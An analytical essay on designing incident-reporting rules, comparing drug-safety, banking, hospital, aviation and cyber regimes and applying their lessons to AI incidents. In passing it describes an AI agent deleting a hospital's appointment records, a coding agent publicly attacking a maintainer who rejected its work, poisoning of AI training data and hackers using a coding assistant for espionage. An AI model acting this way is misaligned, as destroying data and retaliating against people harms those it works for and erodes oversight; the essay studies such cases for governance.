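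*Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) includes a breakdown of the 160 reports that shows why most were uninformative. More than half concerned side effects that the sponsors had already listed as expected. Only 38 met all three criteria, and 16 of those described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway, leaving 22 informative reports.

Of the 138 uninformative reports, sponsors should not have sent 122 to the FDA under its own rule, so the rule's breadth explains at most the other 16. If every sponsor had applied the three criteria correctly, 58% of reports would have been informative instead of 14%.

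The audit also weakens the case for beginning with severe events, because the trigger already required a serious event and most of the reports were still of no use. Very ill people often have heart attacks, get infections or die whether or not they take an experimental drug. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, said in WCG's *The Challenge of Overreporting* (2021), "We do not want to hear about every serious event".

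In such cases, the FDA wants a comparison. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients on a drug have heart attacks, against 12 of 1,000 patients on a placebo. The difference between the groups suggests that the drug is dangerous, which no single heart attack could show. Sending the FDA 42 separate reports instead of one summary would hide that difference. A severity threshold is therefore most useful for harms that rarely have other causes. It works poorly when the harm is already common and the only question is whether the product made it more common.

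The audit covered cancer patients, who are sicker than most people in trials, so other FDA offices may receive a higher share of useful reports. Jarow and colleagues also sampled only the reports that arrived, so they measured the share that were useful but not how many important reactions went unreported.

### Is liability the real culprit?

One could argue that sponsors sent 122 reports that nobody had asked for because they feared the penalty for not reporting, not because the criteria were broad. On this view, the answer is to reduce the penalty and leave the criteria alone.

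Sponsors' own accounts support part of this. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, or CTTI (2016), a project with FDA funding, surveyed 28 staff at sponsors and 201 at trial sites in late 2014. Sponsors said they feared that submitting too few reports would lead to inspections or audits. They also worried about lawsuits, in which a court might think they were hiding something if they had not reported an event that a doctor at a trial site had blamed on the drug. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey is better for finding reasons than for ranking them.

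FDA officials gave a different explanation. According to WCG, which sells software for distributing safety reports, Temple accepted that anxiety plays a part but thought the main reason was that safety analysis is difficult. Deciding whether a drug caused an event requires doctors and statisticians, and small sponsors often have few of either. Forwarding the report takes much less effort. Temple had an interest in putting the responsibility on the companies, just as they had an interest in blaming the regulator. Both explanations could easily be right, because a sponsor that can't do the analysis has more reason to fear getting it wrong.

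Foreign rules also increase the number of reports the FDA receives. International guidance on clinical trials uses the looser "cannot be ruled out" test that the FDA rejected. A sponsor that has already written a report for Europe or Japan can send the FDA a copy with almost no extra work, and WCG describes "better to send than not send" as a common view in the industry. Broad criteria in one country can therefore lead to more weak reports in another, even if the second country's criteria are narrow. An AI developer that must report in several jurisdictions would be tempted to do the same.

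Two companies in CTTI's study provide the best evidence that fear and difficulty can be overcome. One cut its reports by more than 90% within six weeks, and the other by 50–80%, under the same rule and liability as everyone else. With senior managers' support, both appointed more physicians to review events, trained them in how much evidence they needed to attribute an event to a drug, and had them write down their reasoning.

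When the reviewers had too little information to judge an event, they classed it as unrelated to the drug. That removes many unhelpful reports, but it could also remove the first few cases of a real side effect. CTTI's figures show how many reports were removed, but not whether any of them were important.

It is unclear whether sponsors in general have improved since then. Pink Sheet's *IND Safety Reporting* (2018) links to a story in which Temple says the FDA is no longer "getting crap" from sponsors, but WCG maintained in 2021 that over-reporting was worse than ever. The FDA was still explaining the 2010 rule in *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), a final guidance that again tells sponsors to concentrate on suspected reactions that are both serious and unexpected.

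*Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making* (Thompson, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes focus groups with 23 staff at British university trial units. The staff felt torn between reporting in proportion to the risk and protecting themselves from accusations of bad judgment, although British guidance had encouraged the proportionate approach since 2011. Most of the damage in these cases comes from how people expect others to judge their decisions, and a regulator can't change those expectations just by shortening the list of reportable events.

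Still, fear of liability can't fully explain the volume of reports. In the example at the start of this section, the agency gets 5,045 reports if the law asks for half of all minor events and firms simply comply. NASA's voluntary aviation system received its two million reports without any threat of penalties, and NASA accepts that volume because it wants to learn from minor events. The designers of a penalty-free system with broad criteria have chosen to accept low precision.

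Removing the penalty could also reduce coverage. If firms are reluctant to report their own failures, a lower fine may lead them to withhold serious reports as well as doubtful ones. In the formula, s could fall along with f.

### Breadth and vagueness

Fear of a penalty leads to excess reports only when firms are unsure what the rule requires. A firm that knows an event falls outside the criteria has no reason to report it defensively. A trigger's vagueness therefore matters as well as its breadth.

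American banking law has one reporting rule that is broad but clear and another that is vague. Banks must report every cash transaction over $10,000. This rule is broad because most people who handle that much cash are innocent, but the fixed threshold means a bank can't later be accused of misjudging which transactions to report. It also lets criminals avoid reports by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. Lawmakers responded by requiring banks to report anything "suspicious" and, according to Takáts, left the word vague on purpose so that launderers could not plan around it. The vague rule is harder to evade, but it also led to the defensive filing that FinCEN later complained about.

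Precise criteria help firms agree on what to report, but the reports are useful only if the criteria are also well chosen. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues describe how European and American banks once identified suspicious transactions from standardised lists. The banks could apply the lists easily, but innocent customers often met the criteria, and regulators abandoned the approach partly because it generated so many false alarms.

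Vagueness can also lead firms to report too little, the opposite of its effect on the banks. According to Wei and Heim, the American carmakers exploited unclear rules on defect documents to say less, and they also answered investigators' questions in misleading and confusing language.

Firms report some doubtful events and not others because they weigh the expected penalty for silence against the cost of reporting. If there is a 5% chance that a regulator would later call an event reportable, a 10% chance that the regulator would discover it, and a fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is $5,000. A bank that spends $50 on a form about a customer will file it, while a carmaker that expects a report to trigger a $20 million recall will interpret the rule so that it doesn't have to report.

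Clearer wording would help with both firms. If the bank knew that the event was not reportable, its expected penalty would be zero and it could save the $50. If the carmaker knew that its event was reportable, its expected penalty would rise from $5,000 to $100,000, still far less than the cost of the recall. To get the carmaker to report, the regulator would also need a better chance of discovering the defect or a much larger fine, and the larger fine would lead to more defensive reports wherever the wording remained unclear.

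## How the volume of reports overloads an agency

An agency has to take several steps before a report is useful. Suppose the hospital that lost its 40,000 appointment records tells a regulator. A clerk logs the report and checks that it is complete. Someone then looks for duplicates, since the vendor or the developer may have reported the same deletion. Matching duplicates takes time, but they can add facts. In the FAA's database of wildlife collisions, according to Wei and Heim, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from other sources.

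The agency next triages the reports, sorting them quickly to decide which deserve attention first. An analyst reads those closely and follows up, perhaps by asking the vendor for its logs. The agency may then warn other hospitals that run the same agent, and it should tell the hospital that filed the report what came of it. Warnings and feedback provide most of the benefit, but they are the easiest steps to put off because new reports keep arriving.

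### Five analysts and 5,045 reports

A simple ratio shows whether an agency can keep up:

load = reports per year × hours per report ÷ staff hours available

If the load is above 1, the pile of unread reports grows every year.

In the invented industry from the previous section, 100 of the 10,000 events each year are serious. Narrow criteria brought in 179 reports, covering 80 of the serious events, while broad criteria brought in 5,045 reports, covering 95 of them. We now assume that the agency has five analysts with 1,500 hours each a year for this work (7,500 hours in all), and that reading one report carefully takes four hours.

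The narrow regime needs 716 hours, a load of about 0.1. The broad regime needs 20,180 hours, a load of 2.7, so the analysts can read only 37% of the reports. If they chose at random, they would see about 35 serious events, fewer than half as many as under the narrow criteria. Reading the reports in order of arrival would be no better. By the end of the first year, 3,170 reports would be unread, and a new one would wait about 20 months to be read.

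With triage, the broad regime can beat the narrow one. Suppose analysts skim each report for ten minutes and reliably rank the serious ones in the top third. The skimming takes 841 hours, which leaves enough time to read 1,665 reports, almost exactly a third of the total. The analysts then see 94 of the 95 serious events. The broad regime stays ahead as long as at least 86% of the serious reports end up in the top third.

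If each serious event takes 40 hours of phone calls, logs and written findings on top of the time spent reading reports, the narrow regime can still handle all 80 of its serious events with almost half its hours left over. The broad regime runs out of time after about 60. It can again handle more serious events than the narrow regime only if its triage improves enough to put every serious report in the top tenth.

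| Regime | Reports read closely | Serious events handled | Hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only: narrow | 179 | 80 | 716 |
| Reading only: broad, random choice | 1,875 | 35 | 7,500 |
| Reading only: broad, serious reports in top third | 1,665 | 94 | 7,500 |
| With follow-up: narrow | 179 | 80 | 3,916 |
| With follow-up: broad, serious reports in top third | 1,064 | 60 | 7,500 |
| With follow-up: broad, serious reports in top tenth | 505 | 95 | 6,659 |

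Whether broad criteria overload an agency depends on how well it can sort reports and how much it must do with each one. It also depends on the agency's budget, since 14 analysts could read all 5,045 reports without triage.

Reports can also arrive in bursts, which an annual total doesn't show. If a flaw in one popular model affected 300 firms at once, reading their reports would take 1,200 hours, or about eight weeks of the whole team's time.

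### Collecting more than anyone can investigate

England's health service ran the National Reporting and Learning System, one of the largest reporting systems in the world, until replacing it in the 2020s. Under its very broad criteria, staff were to report any unintended or unexpected incident that harmed a patient or could have done so.

In *The problem with incident reporting*, the safety researcher Macrae (2015) argued that incident reporting in health care had gone badly wrong, writing that "we collect too much and do too little". The system was receiving about 1.7 million reports a year, and roughly a fifth of them concerned patients who had fallen. Hospitals already know that patients fall, and Macrae thought they could count common falls better by other means. He also complained that health services celebrated rising numbers of reports, although repeated reports of the same problem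 suggest that nobody has fixed it.

Narrowing the criteria to exclude all falls would still have left about 1.36 million reports. At the national level, clinicians reviewed the reports marked as death or severe harm, while most of the others went into a database that staff could search. Sorting reports this way took little extra work because reporters had already recorded the severity of each incident.

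By a rough estimate in a post on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog, American hospitals spend 40 million hours, worth $2.4 billion, on 30 million reports. Most of that work, according to the post, yields no useful insight. The estimate comes to 80 minutes per report, including the time to write, read, analyse and act on it. At the same rate, England's 1.7 million reports would have occupied about 1,500 people full-time. Even then, hardly any could have led to a proper investigation, which takes far longer than 80 minutes.

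Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) summarises a journal article that also described both local and national systems as overwhelmed by the volume of reports. The article proposed concentrating on learning within each hospital or clinic, where fewer reports arrive and staff know the setting. A research group that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from English and Welsh primary care replied to Macrae in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. The group agreed that collecting more reports was not worthwhile for its own sake, but still saw value in asking particular professions or specialties for them.

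These are essays by experienced people, and none of them compares a broad system with a narrow one. Macrae also blamed a lack of investigation rather than the criteria. He argued that airlines had decades of practice in investigating accidents before they built their reporting systems, while health services copied the reporting without the investigating. Airlines had once had the same trouble. In 1989 British Airways had 47 filing cabinets full of old investigations and far too few staff to search them for trends. Macrae had advised a parliamentary inquiry into how England investigated clinical incidents, so he already had a stake in the remedy he proposed, but his argument is consistent with the arithmetic. If an agency has no time to follow up on reports, narrowing the criteria will reduce their number, but the agency still won't act on them.

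He also did not want a list restricted to severe harm. He proposed specific criteria that would change with the risks and include warning signs such as missing equipment or too few staff. He would keep a catch-all category for anything else that mattered, but he objected to making it the main definition because it gave staff no idea what to look for.

Macrae would also ask for less detail in each report. Early accounts of an accident are usually wrong, so he saw little point in long forms and complicated categories. If a patient receives someone else's medicine, that alone is reason to investigate. Shorter forms save time for both the reporter and the reader, which leaves more time for finding out what happened.

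The FDA has also tried to save time by letting some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of a separate report on each event. The agency receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to medical devices. At four hours each, reading them would take more than 5,000 analysts.

Batching reduced the load but made some problems much harder for outsiders to see. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that a batching programme had kept more than a million reports out of the FDA's public database. In 2016 the public database received fewer than 100 reports of problems with surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 went into the hidden one. A surgeon who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers far more reliable than they were. The FDA ended the programme in 2019, but many manufacturers can still send quarterly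 summaries of malfunctions under a newer scheme. Batching is a sensible way to handle a well-understood problem, as long as the totals are public and someone watches for a sudden rise.

### A forecast for cyber incidents

CIRCIA, the American law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, offers a clear example of an agency planning for a large volume of reports before they arrive. The proposed rule, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cover about 316,000 organisations. CISA expected 25,507 reports in the first year, which it assumed would be 2026, and a total of 210,525 by the end of 2033. Nearly a third would be updates to earlier reports, so requiring a quick first notice and a fuller account later also adds to the load.

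CISA cannot predict the number of reports to within a factor of five, so it cannot know its workload in advance. It assumed that 5% of the organisations would report an incident each year. At 2%, the first-year total would be 9,681, and at 10% it would be 57,149. Under an existing reporting rule for defence contractors, the rate was only 0.725%. For ransom payments, CISA drew a straight line through two years of FBI figures and assumed that every victim pays. The trade associations that accused CISA of underestimating the volume could be right, but CISA could also have overestimated it.

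CISA put the total cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years, of which the government would pay $1.2 billion. The government's share is about $5,700 per report, including the computer systems. In 2024 SecurityWeek reported that the agency had asked for $116 million for the programme, close to the government's average yearly cost in CISA's forecast.

Industry would bear the other $1.4 billion, most of which depends little on how many incidents are reportable. Almost three-quarters is the cost of reading the rule, including the time nearly 13 million organisations would spend finding out that it doesn't apply to them. Filling in the reports accounts for about 5%. Adding the cost of preserving records, which also rises with the number of reports, brings the share to only about 27%. A clearer statement of who is covered might therefore save firms more money than a shorter list of reportable incidents.

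Many commenters warned before CISA drafted the rule that too many reports would hide important trends. CISA replied that it was more worried about getting too few. It accepted that extra reports would eventually add little, but believed technology, better procedures and a well-designed form could make a large volume manageable.

It had a good reason to want more reports. An analyst who sees one break-in at a water company can't tell whether it is an isolated crime or part of a campaign, but ten similar reports from different states may settle the question. An additional report can therefore make the others more useful, even if the incident was minor, whereas in Takáts's model of banking each additional report makes the others less useful. But someone, or some program, has to compare the reports, because analysts reading each one separately would miss the pattern however many analysts there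 were.

CISA proposed to check every report for personal information unrelated to the threat and delete it, using software where possible. A duty like that means every report takes some minimum amount of time, however trivial the incident. The law requires more work on incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to the country's security, economy or public health, because CISA must also look for ways to prevent those from happening again. AI laws could also combine fairly broad intake with narrow follow-up.

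CISA was less ready than this confidence suggests. Its officials said they lacked the technology and staff to handle the reports effectively, according to *Federal Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, a July 2024 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. They planned a reporting portal, a single system for tracking cases, and more hiring, but were putting the technology ahead of some of the hiring. Two years later, the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) wrote to GAO asking it to look into cuts at CISA, citing media reports that they involved nearly 1,000 personnel. By September, the agency was about to replace some of the lost staff while it finished the rule, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

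Nobody yet knows whether the reports would overwhelm CISA. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report to it. CISA had already missed its October 2025 deadline when Gottumukkala (2026) told Congress in January 2026 that it was reviewing comments on how to streamline the requirements. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Many of the comments on the rule had asked for a narrower scope.

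Years of objections to the rule's breadth have at least contributed to the delay, and the agency collects no reports under the rule while the dispute continues. However, the agency also had to reconcile the rule with dozens of other federal reporting requirements, so a narrower proposal might not have taken much less time.

CISA improved its voluntary reporting form in November. According to Mascellino, the form now asks whether the incident involved malware, hacking, deception of staff or an insider, and uses standard terms to describe the attacker's behaviour. Answers like these let a computer group related reports before an analyst opens them.

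### Why NASA can accept almost anything

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report nearly anything related to safety. It still works after half a century and more than two million reports, which seems to refute the claim that broad criteria overload agencies.

The two million reports arrived over 50 years, an average of only about 40,000 a year, although recent years have brought many more. England's hospitals would have sent two million in about 14 months.

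NASA also does much less with each report than a regulator would have to do, and spends few hours on each, because other organisations do the time-consuming work. Analysts with long experience of flying or air traffic control read every report soon after it arrives. They look first for hazards that need immediate attention, and alert the FAA or whoever can fix the problem. They put the reports into a database, but analyse only some of them in depth. NASA removes the names, so it doesn't investigate the reporter, and it can't order anyone to make changes.

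This makes NASA a good model for an AI agency that wants to learn from a wide range of events, but a poor guide to the workload of a regulator that must investigate each report, decide whether the developer broke the law and defend that decision in court. Workload is therefore another reason, besides reporters' fear of penalties, to keep learning and enforcement in separate bodies.

The railway copy of the system failed because few companies joined. Railway workers could use it only if their employer signed up, and large freight companies were reluctant to give up the right to discipline staff who reported. Airline pilots, by contrast, have a strong incentive to report, because a prompt report of an unintentional breach can usually spare them a penalty. An agency that prepares for a high volume of reports may still receive very few. Narrower criteria would not have helped the railway system,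 which had almost no reports to process.

### Sorting by machine

The invented example works only if a ten-minute glance reliably finds the serious reports. Software might do this faster. In 2017 Ying Wang and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney published tests of programs that sorted Australian hospital incident reports by type and severity. On a realistic mix of reports, the programs caught a little over 80% of the incidents that posed an extreme risk, but only about one in ten of the reports they flagged as extreme risk belonged in that category.

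A program with the same rates would still be useful. In the example, it would flag about 790 of the 5,045 reports, 79 of them serious. The analysts could read all of these in 3,160 hours and spend the rest of the year reading 1,085 others at random, which would turn up about four more serious events. That would bring the total to 83, compared with 80 under narrow criteria. If they also had to spend 40 hours following up each serious event, they would have to give up most of the random reading, and the advantage would disappear.

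Language models interpret reports much better than the programs of 2017, which relied mainly on the words a report contained. A current model can make sense of a confused account, identify when two firms are describing the same failure, and draft questions for the reporter. It can process all 5,045 reports at very little cost. CISA's belief that technology would make large volumes manageable therefore looks more reasonable now than it did in 2024. But CISA offered no measurement to support it, and a test on old hospital reports cannot show how many serious AI incidents a language model would miss.

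Some of those misses would happen however capable the model was. On Saturday morning, the hospital in the example did not yet know that an AI agent had deleted its appointments, so a report sent then would look like an ordinary computer failure to a human or a model. Firms also write their own reports, and one that wants to avoid attention can describe a serious event in dull language. Sorting reports again when updates arrive would help in the hospital's case, but not with an evasive firm.

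An agency can check its triage by having analysts read a random sample of the reports that the software ranked low. This is worth doing, but it takes a lot of work because serious events are so rare. Suppose the software puts 3,363 reports in the bottom two-thirds, and analysts spend 1,200 hours reading 300 of them. If they find no serious events, they can be 95% confident only that the software missed no more than about 30, which would still be nearly a third of all the serious events reported that year.

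## What a high severity threshold misses

A severity threshold limits an agency's workload by exempting most events from reporting. In the invented industry of the last two sections, narrow criteria reduced reports of serious events by only 15 a year, but that industry had 100 serious events every year. If a law covers only deaths and disasters, the agency may go years without a report.

### Two years without a report

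Suppose a new law covers only disasters, which happen on average once every two years, independently of one another. The chance that none happens in t years is e^(−0.5t), which is about 37% for two years. If firms report only 80% of disasters, the agency has about a 45% chance of receiving no reports in its first two years.

The agency would learn very little from two years without a report. That result would be unsurprising if disasters happened every two years on average, and almost certain if they happened once a century. Even if firms reported every disaster, it would rule out only rates above about 1.5 a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. A legislator might still conclude that the industry was safe, or that the reporting law was a waste of money.

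The agency would also be slow to notice that things were getting worse. Suppose it raises an alarm if it receives at least two disaster reports in a two-year period. The agency has a 26% chance of a false alarm if the rate stays at one disaster every two years, and a 41% chance of missing the change if the rate doubles. Suppose the law also covers near misses, and there are 30 of them for every disaster. The agency would then expect about 30 near-miss reports in two years, or 60 if the rate doubled. With the alarm set at 45 reports, the chance of either mistake is below 3%.

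A lack of reports is a particular problem for a regime that is supposed to broaden its criteria with experience. An agency with no reports has nothing to review, so it would have to hear about new risks from journalists or researchers before it could ask firms about them.

This arithmetic favours near misses only if they become more common when disasters do.

### How common near misses are

Near misses greatly outnumber disasters, but the ratio depends on how each is defined. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, harmless incidents outnumbered those with major harm by more than 80 to one. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm events. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* gives a figure of about 7,700 near misses for every serious medical accident.

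Even a single set of records can produce very different ratios of less serious to more serious events, depending on where the line is drawn. *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting* analyses 2,563 voluntary reports from a Dutch hospital about surgery and the care around it. Staff filed 1,263 near misses and 1,300 adverse events, almost one to one. Only 414 of the adverse events had consequences for the patient, so counting near misses, there were about five harmless events for each harmful one. Two events were catastrophic, which is one for every 1,300 or so reports.

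A drafter therefore can't borrow a ratio from medicine to forecast how many near-miss reports an AI agency would receive.

### Do near misses and disasters have the same causes?

The belief that small and severe accidents mostly have the same causes goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked in the insurance industry and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle. Heinrich thought a company could learn how to prevent the worst accidents by studying the many small ones. If he was right, a regime that collects only severe events throws away most of the evidence.

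Nobody can check Heinrich's data. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reports that even a later edition's co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents without explaining why. In the first edition they all had the same cause, in the second they were "similar", and in the third they also involved the same person. Manuele points out that a builder who falls from the tenth floor does not have a ten-in-eleven chance of escaping injury. Heinrich's "major" injuries included nearly everything that needed more than first aid, so people misread the triangle when they take it to mean that one accident in 330 is fatal.

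Manuele's most useful evidence comes from American workers' compensation claims between 1999 and 2003. Claims worth less than $2,000 fell about three times as much as those worth $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as much as those above $50,000. Employers had made more progress in preventing small injuries than large ones.

Wright (2002) argues in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* that figures like these do not settle the question of causes. If a factory installs non-slip floors, it will have fewer sprained wrists but just as many electrocutions, so minor injuries will fall without a matching fall in severe ones. That difference doesn't show whether electrocutions and near-electrocutions have the same causes, which is what a regulator would want to know.

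Wright directly tested whether near misses and more serious incidents have the same causes, and published the test with Tjerk van der Schaaf in 2004. She divided 240 incidents at one British railway company into near misses, incidents that damaged property, and incidents that injured or killed someone, then coded each one using a list of 21 possible causes. Only three causes differed significantly between the groups: poor training, poor procedures, and errors due to lack of knowledge. Wright called this "qualified support" for the idea of common causes.

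The word "qualified" is warranted because she assigned 750 codes in all, an average of about 12 per cause in each group, and fairly large differences can go undetected with numbers that small. The incidents also came from different sources, including management inquiries and a confidential scheme for staff, and the people running them may not look for the same causes. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) later ran another test in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, using Dutch data on trains that passed a red signal. The accidents and the near misses again had the same pattern of causes.

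Other research, however, suggests that incidents with the potential for serious harm tend to have different causes from those without it. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article from the American Society of Safety Professionals, describes a study of incidents at seven multinational companies in 2008 and 2009. The researchers read accounts of each incident and judged whether a repeat could realistically kill or seriously injure someone. They found this potential in 21% of reported cases. They then compared the causes of 55 incidents that had this potential, including some that did cause serious injuries, with those of 35 that did not. Failures in life-saving rules and programmes, such as those for working at height, accounted for 42% of the first group and none of the second. Human factors unrelated to those rules accounted for 11% of the first group and 74% of the second.

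Part of this contrast comes from the method. A fall from a scaffold counts as potentially serious because of the height, so work at height naturally turns up mainly among the potentially serious cases. The researchers also deliberately left out explosions and other disasters with several deaths, which are the closest parallel to the AI accidents that worry people most.

Evidence from mining suggests that minor incidents can help predict deaths even if the two have different causes. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used records from more than 25,000 sites and found that less severe incidents at a site helped predict a later death there. The link weakened as the incidents became milder. According to ISHN's *The safety triangle*, an interview about the study, this pattern appeared when the researchers measured severity by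 lost working days but not when they used the regulator's own categories. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found that minor incidents at a mine can predict deaths in a later year. The reason may be that a mine with poor safety practices has more accidents of every kind. In that case, minor incidents could help an inspector choose which mines to visit without explaining what causes the deaths.

These findings fit together if a near miss is most informative when mainly luck prevented a disaster. The main difference between a train that passes a red signal on an empty line and one that collides is whether another train was there. A sprained wrist on the station stairs has little to do with either. In the invented hospital case, the agent that deleted the appointments could have deleted records of patients' allergies if it had had access to them, so the deletion is worth reporting even though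 nobody got hurt. A regulator would learn almost nothing from a typing error in one appointment letter.

### Ten AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested their eight criteria for an international response on ten documented AI incidents. The procedure takes the criteria in order:

1. Causation: was AI a causal factor, and how confident can the assessor be?
2. Scope: do existing rules exclude this area, as they often do for military uses?
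3. Immediate escalation: did a model assist with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Harm: what kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
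7. Irreversibility: will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems share?

The outcome is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is needed. For each case, the team worked out which criterion would have been triggered and what evidence was available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see what would change the outcome.

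| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including minors | Escalate | Pattern and combined severity |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss with severe potential |
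| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Pattern and combined severity |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
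| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The procedure worked best on sudden, severe incidents where AI had a clear role. Gomez and colleagues traced its difficulties to four patterns they also found in existing AI laws: triggers that require confirmed harm, rules that treat each incident separately, thresholds that nobody can test in practice, and rules that cover only single events when the harm is continuous.

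A threshold can be too abstract to test. A developer can't search its logs for "an infringement of fundamental rights" until someone defines the phrase in observable terms. A numerical threshold is easier to test but can exclude widespread harm. If a law set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, the figures Gomez and colleagues cite from California's SB 53, a data breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would not meet it.

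The test illustrates how criteria can fail, but not how often they do. Gomez and colleagues designed the procedure, chose the ten incidents and judged the results themselves. They recommend exercises with outside participants and acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers. It isn't obvious, for example, which of the three conditions for immediate escalation the spying campaign met. The ten incidents included no routine software failures, so the test can't show how many false alarms the procedure would raise. Because the procedure concerns international action, it might also discard incidents that a national regulator should hear about.

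### Small harms that add up

At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 of these images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimated that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but all of them together would score 4 or 5. A rule with a high threshold that assesses each image separately would therefore never require a report, however many images people made.

Adding incidents together requires a rule for what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether the same failure recurring in many places is one incident or many. The choice matters a great deal when one model serves millions of people. A regulator could receive 6,700 reports an hour if it counts every image, but only one report if it counts the faulty safeguard that allowed the images.

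Severity scales also measure this kind of harm poorly. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those scores. Gomez and colleagues still classed both as severe enough to escalate, partly because regulators had already treated them as serious. That may well be the right answer, but it came from the assessors' judgment rather than the scale, and a company applying the same scale to its own product could just as easily have left the rating at 3.

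Some harms occur continuously rather than as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to "disempower" the user, for example by distorting the person's beliefs or values, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Because such harm crosses borders every day, a regime that treats its mere existence as a trigger would require constant reports, and one that doesn't would leave the regulator unaware of it.

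Gomez and colleagues propose reporting changes in the rate of harm. Banks already do something similar with fraud. They expect some losses and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the proposal has three steps. Developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI's risk factors and Anthropic's disempowerment measure overlap but don't match. Developers would then monitor those categories continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, regulators would decide what should be reported, such as a sudden spike, a sustained rise, or a rate above a fixed limit.

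With enough data, a developer can detect even a small change. Suppose a developer checks a random million users each week and finds signs of a mental health crisis in 700 of them, or 0.07%. Chance alone would usually move that number by less than about 50, so a rise to 800 would strongly suggest that something had changed, perhaps after a model update. If the service had 700 million weekly users, that would mean about 70,000 more people showing those signs, although no single conversation would have met a severity threshold.

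A rate can also mislead. If the number of users doubled to 1.4 billion while the rate fell to 0.05%, the developer could report an improvement even though the number of affected people had grown from 490,000 to 700,000. A change in the software that detects the signs could also move the rate while users' health stayed the same. A stable rate may still be unacceptable, which is why the fixed limit matters. Gomez and colleagues add that there are still too few recorded incidents to set reliable baselines, and that private developers hold most of the conversation data.

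### When the developer never sees the harm

Suppose a developer finds that its model has given someone detailed instructions for making a toxin. The developer closes the account and never learns what the person did next. If someone falls ill months later, the hospital won't know about the conversation. A law that requires the developer to report only confirmed harm would probably produce no report, although the developer had the most useful information while police could still have acted.

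Stolen model weights create the same problem, because the thief uses them on computers that the developer can't see. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". They argue that a duty to report before harm is justified when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the event and its consequences. They think reporting should be mandatory because the developer often has the least incentive to volunteer the information.

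Staff and users may also notice harm before engineers or monitoring tools detect it. In the hospital case, staff knew about the missing appointments long before an engineer found that an AI agent had deleted them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that developers may be unable to detect harms spread thinly across many people, so someone has to collect reports from those affected.

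Some incidents would not show up in developers' reports. Journalists, intelligence agencies and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns in the test, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even pooled data from every AI developer would not have revealed the pattern.

### What dangerous industries report before anyone gets hurt

Rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms already require reports before harm occurs. The official definitions of an incident in these sectors include precursors, meaning events that could be early steps towards a disaster. Ortega classes all three sectors, along with frontier AI, as "security-critical" because their worst accidents could cause at least thousands of deaths within months, and argues that AI rules should also count precursors as incidents.

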